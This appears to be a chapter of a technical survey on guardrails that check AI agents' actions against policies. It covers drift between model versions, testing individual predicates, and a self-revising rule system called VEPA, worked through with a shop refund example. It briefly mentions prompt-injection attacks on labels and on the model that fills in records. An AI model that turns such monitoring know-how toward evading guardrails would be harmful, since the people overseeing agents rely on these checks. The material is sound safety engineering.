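Most evidence on how much judgments change between versions comes from models that grade text. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. The share they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, given the same prompt, put 33% of research proposals on different sides of a cut-off. One of the open-weight models they tested became more lenient, so newer models are not always stricter. Newer versions are not reliably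 more accurate either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports no consistent improvement when newer models judge whether search results are relevant, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found none between successive releases of one commercial model.

Predicates such as whether a customer asked for compensation probably drift less, because they are much less vague than whether a paper deserves acceptance. SCOPE provides some evidence for this. Moving from the weakest to the strongest of three models raised accuracy by an average of 0.26 with a single optimised prompt, but by only 0.09 with compiled programs. Accuracy still depends somewhat on the model. When Mazza and Levi ran programs developed with GPT-5.4 nano unchanged on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.91 on handovers and fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on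 fitness messages.

A company can avoid drift by keeping the old model, and *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* recommends using a fixed model version and reporting it. Keeping the old model is easy if it is open-weight and runs on the company's own computers. But a provider can withdraw a hosted model, and Zhang and Yang caution that naming a dated version does not freeze the weights.

### Labelled cases for each predicate

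The direct way to detect drift is to test each predicate separately. The policy's owner labels a set of texts, including borderline ones, and the maintainers run them through any new model before switching. For `explicitly_asked`, the set might include:

| Customer's message | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| "I want compensation." | Yes |
| "Isn't there something you can do for me?" | No |
| "My friend got a voucher last time." | No |
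| "I don't want compensation, just another flight." | No |

If the new model returns "yes" for the second message, the maintainers know which predicate has changed and can make its description more precise. Tests of the whole guardrail are less informative because other conditions can hide a wrong answer. In the contract rule, for example, a mistake about written confirmation has no effect when the definition does not cover oral disclosures.

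Testing 50 cases for each of PL-Guard's 16 predicates would require 800 labels, which would need revision whenever the official interpretation changes. Even if a model gets all 50 cases for a predicate right, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Zhang and Yang propose a smaller check for models that give scores, using about 200 calls on reference cases. It distinguishes a shift of the whole scale, which recalibration can correct, from a change in the order of the cases, which recalibration can't correct. The same distinction would apply to PL-Guard's probabilities, since moving the threshold can correct only a shift of the whole scale.

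None of the three guardrail papers tested its predicates this way. Chatterji and colleagues graded only the chatbot's final answers, and acknowledge that the probabilities are uncalibrated. SCOPE comes closest because it generates cases aimed at a single predicate, but the labels are for the whole policy's verdict, so the software has to infer which predicate was at fault. Malik and colleagues checked one non-compliant passage for each rule by hand, which shows whether the rule can detect a violation but not whether it also flags acceptable clauses.

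### The case for having no formal rules

If a language model has to interpret the terms anyway, a company could give it the whole policy and let it decide. This guardrail has no rule set to become outdated. When the shop cuts its refund window to 14 days, the manager edits the policy document and the guardrail uses the new text for the next request. Nobody has to find the affected rules, translate the amendment into code or check the translation, so there are no mistranslations and no need for scarce experts. Because the model is given the whole policy, including any statement of its purpose, it might also detect that the author had forgotten about gifts.

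Models have become better at this. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check an agent's actions against up to 100 rules supplied at run time. The training data included pairs of cases in which the agent acted the same way but the policy differed in a permission, threshold or exception. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right on 89.3% of their own test cases, compared with 59.0% for a guard model of the same size trained on fixed categories of harm. On DynaBench, an older test of user-defined rules, it scored 71.8%, while DynaGuard, a larger model made by that test's developers, scored 80.1%. DynaGuard scored 64.1% on the AdaGuard cases. Each model does better on its own developers' benchmark, so neither result predicts accuracy on another company's policy.

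SCOPE's results also support having a model read the policy directly, since GPT-5.5 beat the small model's compiled programs on every task. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search for a good program on the fitness task ended with a single predicate covering the whole policy, so splitting the policy up had no benefit. Newer models are stronger than any of these, so the accuracy advantage of compiling a policy will probably keep shrinking.

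In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made similar changes to the documents that tell their models how to behave. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced Anthropic's list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organised OpenAI's guidance around five values and retired much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. These documents shape the model itself and are not guardrails, but the argument applies to both, because a model that knows the reason for a rule can apply it to a case the rule's author did not foresee. Both companies still kept some firm limits.

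### What a company gives up

A model can read an amended policy and still not follow the amendment. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) edited the rules given to a model with 2 billion parameters without retraining it. The model gives two verdicts, one "compliant" or "violation" and the other "safe" or "unsafe". When the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the first verdict stayed at "compliant" in all six cases that had become violations. The second correctly changed to "unsafe" in all six, but it was also "unsafe" in six cases where data was kept for only 14 days, which the new limit allowed. A larger model would very likely do better, but a program that compares two numbers cannot make this mistake. A company that relies on a model to read its rules needs test cases for its edits, just as a company with coded rules does.

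A model can also interpret the same text differently from one case to the next. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model told to "minimize harm", which may count only physical injury in one case and include emotional harm in another. Courts limit such variation through precedent and appeals, but the methods for training models on written principles have no equivalent. In the paper's tests on 5,000 scenarios from real chats, rewriting ambiguous rules or adding instructions on how to interpret them made judgments more consistent. A policy that a model reads directly therefore needs careful drafting and upkeep, even if nobody translates it into code.

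The biggest drawback of having a model read the policy is that the company loses the guarantee that a coded check will block every action that breaks its rule, provided that its data are right. The company has only an error rate estimated from tests. It also can't use a solver to list everyone an amendment affects, as Cedar's software could for the bulk discount, and has to test a sample of cases instead.

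Auditors also lose information. With PolicyGuard, they can see which question the model answered wrongly and which clause it relied on, but not why it gave that answer. AdaGuard writes an explanation for each verdict, but Feng and colleagues trained it by rewarding correct verdicts, without checking that the explanations were factually correct. To reproduce an old decision, the company would need the old model as well as the old policy, and even then the model might answer differently on a second run.

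Direct reading also leaves two older problems unsolved. A model that receives only the current text will apply it to past events, the same mistake that led to the wrong conclusion that Alice was a citizen. It also can't take into account a ruling that the legal department emailed but nobody added to the policy.

A company can use both designs in one policy. Amounts, dates and identities belong in code, where the guarantee is worth having and translation is easy. Code offers no such guarantee for rules about politeness or explicit requests, so a company loses much less by leaving those to a model's judgment. The two designs can also check each other. SCOPE already uses a strong model that reads the full policy to label cases while it builds a program. A company could give that model the amended policy after every edit and look for cases where its verdict differs from the program's. Mazza and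 Levi did not test this, but it would reveal many stale rules before they affected a customer.

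## VEPA, a guardrail that revises its own rules

In the systems described so far, a person had to start every change to the formal rules. In October 2026, researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina presented VEPA, a guardrail that proposes, checks and installs changes to its own rules (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). It starts with no rules and no policy document, and learns its rules from the agent's past actions, each labelled "allow" or "refuse".

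### From an agent's action to a decision

VEPA turns each action into a record with eight parts: the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each part has fields, and each field has a fixed list of possible values. A small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fills in the record from the agent's log and enters "unknown" for anything missing or unclear in the log.

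A rule has one or more conditions, joined by "and", and a decision. One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples stops confidential data from leaving the organisation:

```
refuse  if  data.sensitivity in {confidential}
            and recipient.affiliation in {external}
```

The only other operator is `not_in`, which needs care because the program treats "unknown" as an ordinary value. A rule that allows a message when `data.sensitivity not_in {confidential}` also allows messages containing data of unknown sensitivity, unless "unknown" is on the list too.

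If an active rule fits the record, its decision is final. Otherwise the rule set abstains, and in the full system a language model decides with the rules in its prompt. A model can misread the log, as with the predicates in SCOPE and PolicyGuard, but the rules always give the same result for the same record.

### How a new rule gets in

At fixed intervals, VEPA receives labels for some of the actions it has judged. It sorts the stored records into correct cases and failures, where the current rules give the wrong decision or none. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, takes examples of both and proposes a patch that adds, deletes, rewrites, splits or merges rules. VEPA considers up to 30 patches per update.

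A program rejects any patch that uses a field or value outside the schema, or that creates a conflict. Let d_r be the decision of rule r, and Scope(r) the set of all possible records that meet its conditions. Rules r and s conflict if:

```
d_r ≠ d_s   and   Scope(r) ∩ Scope(s) ≠ ∅
```

In words, they give opposite decisions and at least one possible record triggers both. A rule set π is conflict-free if it contains no such pair:

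```
ConflictFree(π) = 1   if and only if, for all r and s in π,
                      d_r ≠ d_s  implies  Scope(r) ∩ Scope(s) = ∅
```

Because the definition covers every possible record, the check can find a clash before any customer triggers it. The check is also quick, since two rules overlap if every field has a value that satisfies both. VEPA runs it on every patch, whereas maintainers using the MAKE tools of 1992 had to start the consistency checks themselves after an amendment. When the program rejects a patch for a conflict, it gives the model the clashing rules so that the next attempt can avoid the conflict.

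This condition rules out Catala's way of writing a general rule with separate exceptions, because the exception and the general rule would conflict. In VEPA, the general rule's own conditions have to exclude the exceptional cases.

The other danger is regression, meaning that a patch breaks something that worked. Let C be the set of correct cases, each with a record e and a label y. G_old(e) is the current rules' decision and G_π(e) is the proposed rules' decision:

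```
Reg(π)  =  { (e, y) in C :  G_old(e) = y  and  G_π(e) ≠ y }
```

These are the stored cases that the current rules get right and the proposed rules would get wrong or leave undecided.

VEPA allows regressions. It gives each conflict-free patch one score for repairing failures and another for preserving correct answers, both from 0 to 1, and chooses the patch whose lower score is highest. A patch with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 therefore beats one with 0.9 and 0.6.

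VEPA uses labelled cases to estimate the error rate of each rule in the chosen set, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. It activates a rule when the median estimate falls to 5%, which takes 13 supporting cases if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule. Nobody has to approve these changes, whereas Amazon's console requires a person to accept edits.

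### Accuracy and cost

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent logs from three benchmarks: two ASSEBench sets from *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) and one from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Logs | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench-Safety | 1,476 | 670 | 806 |
| ASSEBench-Security | 817 | 408 | 409 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 503 | 497 |

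They shuffled the logs and divided them into rounds. Each method judged a round, then received labels for half of it and updated itself before the next. They repeated this with five random orders. The score is a cumulative F1, averaged over "allow" and "refuse" decisions, so early mistakes continue to count.

VEPA's main baselines keep their rules in plain language for a model to interpret. AGrail maintains a safety checklist. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns reported mistakes into general guidance and adds narrower rules where similar cases have opposite labels. The other baselines are Flash-Lite without memory and two older rule-learning algorithms, Hoeffding Tree and RIPPER.

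| Final F1 score | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three benchmarks mixed, 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| The same, with labels for only 5% of logs | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mixed, 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mixed, 30 rounds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In the 10-round mixed test, LiSA and AGrail levelled off while VEPA kept improving. RIPPER finished at 0.79 and Hoeffding Tree at 0.76. On separate benchmarks, VEPA's lead ranged from 0.02 on ASSEBench-Safety, where it scored 0.81, to 0.09 on ATBench, where it scored 0.76. By the last round, its active rules covered 80% to 89% of new logs.

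Most of these comparisons include only the logs that VEPA's active rules cover. This favours VEPA, even though every method judges the same logs, because VEPA abstains when it has little evidence. VEPA also came first in a test without this advantage, which included all logs and used a language model to judge those the rules didn't cover.

A score of 0.81 on roughly balanced data means about one decision in five was wrong, even though each active rule had passed a test for an error rate of about 5%. One likely reason is that the stored cases used to suggest a rule also count as evidence for it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the counts optimistic, and suggest counting only cases that weren't used to create the rule. The test is also lenient by design, because a median of 5% leaves an even chance that the true error rate is higher.

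They measured each part's contribution by removing one part at a time, counting every abstention as an error. The final score fell by 0.13 without the program that checks patches, by 0.04 when the search kept only the latest candidate instead of a range of good ones, and by 0.03 when rules were activated without waiting for evidence. Checking also helps another self-revising guardrail. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found security flaws in over 20% of the checks that two models first wrote, and an auditing model removed most of these flaws.

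VEPA also introduced fewer new errors when it updated its rules. After updates, it got 3.8% of previously correct cases wrong, compared with 6.6% for Hoeffding Tree, 7.5% for AGrail, 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for RIPPER.

Evaluating a rule with three conditions takes about a quarter of a millisecond, but a model also has to fill in a record for every action, which takes far longer. Each update requires up to 30 proposals from the larger model.

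### Three stored cases, read in two ways

Suppose the shop uses VEPA for refunds. The fields hold categories instead of numbers, so the schema sorts purchases by age into `0-14`, `15-30` and `over_30` days. The current rule allows refunds in the first two groups. The system has stored three cases:

| Case | Age of purchase | Item | Label | Current decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | Ordinary | Allow | Allow |
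| 2 | 20 days | Ordinary | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | 20 days | Clearance | Refuse | Allow |

Case 3 is a failure, so the model proposes a new rule:

```
refuse  if  purchase_age in {15-30}
```

To avoid a conflict, the patch also narrows the old rule to `0-14`. The patched rules decide cases 1 and 3 correctly but refuse case 2, which is a regression.

First suppose that the shop's policy has always excluded clearance items and the rule set lacked the exception. The update then repairs a mistake, and the label on case 2 is still correct. A ban on regressions correctly rejects the proposal. A better patch refuses clearance items and limits the old rule to other items, which gives the right answer in all three cases.

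Now suppose that the shop has never had a rule about clearance items, but cut its refund window from 30 days to 14 for requests made from 1 June. Cases 1 and 2 date from May. Case 3 dates from June and involves a clearance item only by coincidence. The proposed rule is now correct, and a customer like the one in case 2 should get the opposite answer. The ban still blocks that rule. The clearance patch passes because it matches all three labels and creates no conflict, but under it the shop would wrongly keep refunding ordinary boots after 20 days and refuse clearance boots after 10.

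If case 3 had involved an ordinary item, its record would have been identical to case 2's. A rule set can't give different answers for identical records, so the ban would have blocked every correct update.

*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) calls these two kinds of change "revision", which means learning more about an unchanged world, and "update", which means keeping up with a world that has changed. Changing Joe's salary in the database after he gets a 5% raise is an update, because the old figure was correct before the raise. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* adds that new evidence alone generally cannot show whether the world has changed. Similarly, the label on case 3 shows that a refusal was right, but not why.

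### Regression tests tied to a version of the policy

The shop can remove the obstacle by storing, with each case, the version of the policy that governed it. A regression check for version v then uses only the cases with that version. With w for the version stored with a case:

```
Reg_v(π)  =  { (e, y, w) in C :  w = v  and  G_old(e) = y
                                 and  G_π(e) ≠ y }
```

For the repair, all three cases have the same version, so case 2 still blocks the bad proposal. For the amendment, cases 1 and 2 belong to the 30-day policy and case 3 to the 14-day policy, so the new rule no longer counts as a regression. Case 2 remains a test for the old rules, which the shop may need for a dispute about a request made in May.

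The version alone is not enough to determine which patch is right. Case 3 is the only case under the 14-day policy, and the clearance patch also decides it correctly. The policy's owner has to add a case that distinguishes the two explanations, such as an ordinary item after 20 days with the label "refuse". Somebody also has to confirm that case 1 is still "allow", because otherwise a patch that refused refunds after 10 days could be accepted. Versioning each clause instead of the whole document would reduce this work, because a shorter refund window does not affect the cases about who counts as the account holder.

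The relevant version of a rule is usually the one in force when the events took place, even if the case is decided later. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes exceptions, such as newer provisions that fill gaps in an earlier law. If a court annuls a rule from the start, old labels that relied on it become wrong and need correcting.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) presents a set of 1,670 Thai legal questions built on this principle. Each question comes from a court decision and is paired with both the law in force on the decision date and the current law. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment. The court rejected her claim because the law did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them, so a model that used the current text gave the wrong answer for 2014.

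When 13 models used the current text of amended sections, their scores fell by an average of 0.25 points out of 10. Scores fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and did not fall where only the wording had changed. Of 156,650 Thai decisions, 50.7% cited law that lawmakers had since amended or repealed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that only nine recorded the version of a statute and none graded models on it.

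New tests of this kind are fairly easy to produce. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a language model writes legal questions whose facts date from when an earlier version of a German law applied, so the current version gives the wrong answer.

### An amendment under VEPA's own checks

VEPA penalises regressions but doesn't forbid them, so it could accept the 14-day rule. Keeping the old rules scores zero on the failures, so a patch that repairs some failures and preserves some earlier answers will score higher. But VEPA stores no policy versions and keeps all its old labels. Once it adopts the new rule, case 2 becomes a failure, and the model may receive it as a mistake to repair at the next update.

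The old labels also delay the new rule's activation. Suppose that in May the shop stored 20 correct refunds for purchases 15 to 30 days old. Those 20 cases contradict the new rule, so under VEPA's formula it needs about 390 supporting cases before it becomes active. Until then, no active rule covers these requests, and the language model has to decide them.

If the search doesn't find a suitable patch, the old rule can stay active for a long time. A rule with 100 supporting cases loses its authority at the fifth contradiction, but one with 1,000 can withstand about 50. This protects good rules from occasional bad labels, but it also protects an outdated rule that was right for years. The old refund rule keeps gaining support from requests made within 14 days, which are still valid. If fewer than one labelled request in 20 is for a purchase 15 to 30 days old, contradictions may never be frequent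 enough to deactivate the rule.

Nguyen and colleagues designed VEPA to handle new failures and did not test it on changes to a source text. It has no source text to compare its rules with, so its rules have no links to clauses. In the experiments, the labels stayed the same and the logs came in random order, so no correct answer became wrong partway through.

ASSEBench already has the data for such a test. Luo and colleagues had experts judge its ambiguous logs again under a strict and a lenient standard, so the same behaviour can have different labels. Researchers could use the strict labels for the first five rounds and the lenient ones for the next five, then count how many rounds VEPA needs to adapt, with and without versions attached to the stored cases.

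Nguyen and colleagues list other limits. The model that fills in the records can get them wrong, either by mistake or because of an attack, and the guarantees don't cover decisions by the fallback model. The rules can only allow or refuse, and cannot express requirements that involve time, relationships or multiple steps. VEPA cannot add fields or values to its schema, so if the shop chose a 21-day window, no rule could express it until somebody split the `15-30` category.

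### Who supplies the labels

The labels in these experiments were unusually good. Human experts labelled ASSEBench, and five reviewers checked all 1,000 simulated logs in ATBench, changing only five of the "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts. Few companies can review their agents' work this thoroughly.

LiSA is designed for user reports, which Kim and colleagues expect to be few and unreliable. Users may misidentify what went wrong or report a preference as a safety problem. After an amendment, the reports would also overrepresent wrongful refusals. Customers will complain if the shop extends its refund window and the guardrail still refuses them, but if the shop shortens the window, those who receive a refund they are no longer due have little reason to report it. VEPA's experiments avoided this bias by revealing labels for a random half of the logs.

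*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) relies on a trusted developer or tester who tries out an agent before release and can explain a mistake in words. An explanation can include information that a bare label lacks. For example, "Refuse, because the window is 14 days from 1 June" identifies an amendment and gives its date, so a system that stored the explanation could tell cases 2 and 3 apart.

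Wrong labels affect VEPA's rules by misleading the model that proposes patches and by changing the evidence counts. VEPA performed fairly well when the researchers flipped 10% of labels at random. It also reached 0.83, against 0.81 for the best baseline, when they corrupted 10% of labels only in cases of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An outdated handbook causes a different kind of error, because the wrong labels consistently support the old rule. For example, a reviewer who has not heard about the June change will mislabel every request between 15 and 30 days. If the reviewer learns of the change on 20 June, somebody needs both that date and the date of the change to find and correct the labels from the preceding weeks.

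Even prompt, accurate labels arrive after the guardrail's decision, so VEPA can detect an amendment from its own failures only after it has wrongly allowed or refused something. For new attacks, a fast response may be good enough. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail that monitors live traffic for unfamiliar attacks and adapts in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. It closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios in two months. New attacks are visible in the traffic, but an amendment may not be, because a request to refund 20-day-old boots looks the same on 31 May and 1 June.

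To prevent the first violation, the shop has to get the information from the policy itself. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) describes a system for web agents in which a language model extracts rules from external documents and stores them in a database. The policy's owner could also invent cases with the new answers when the policy changes and give them to VEPA before 1 June. The new rule would need at least 13 such cases, or about 390 if the 20 old refunds stay in the archive, so having somebody edit the rule directly would be quicker.
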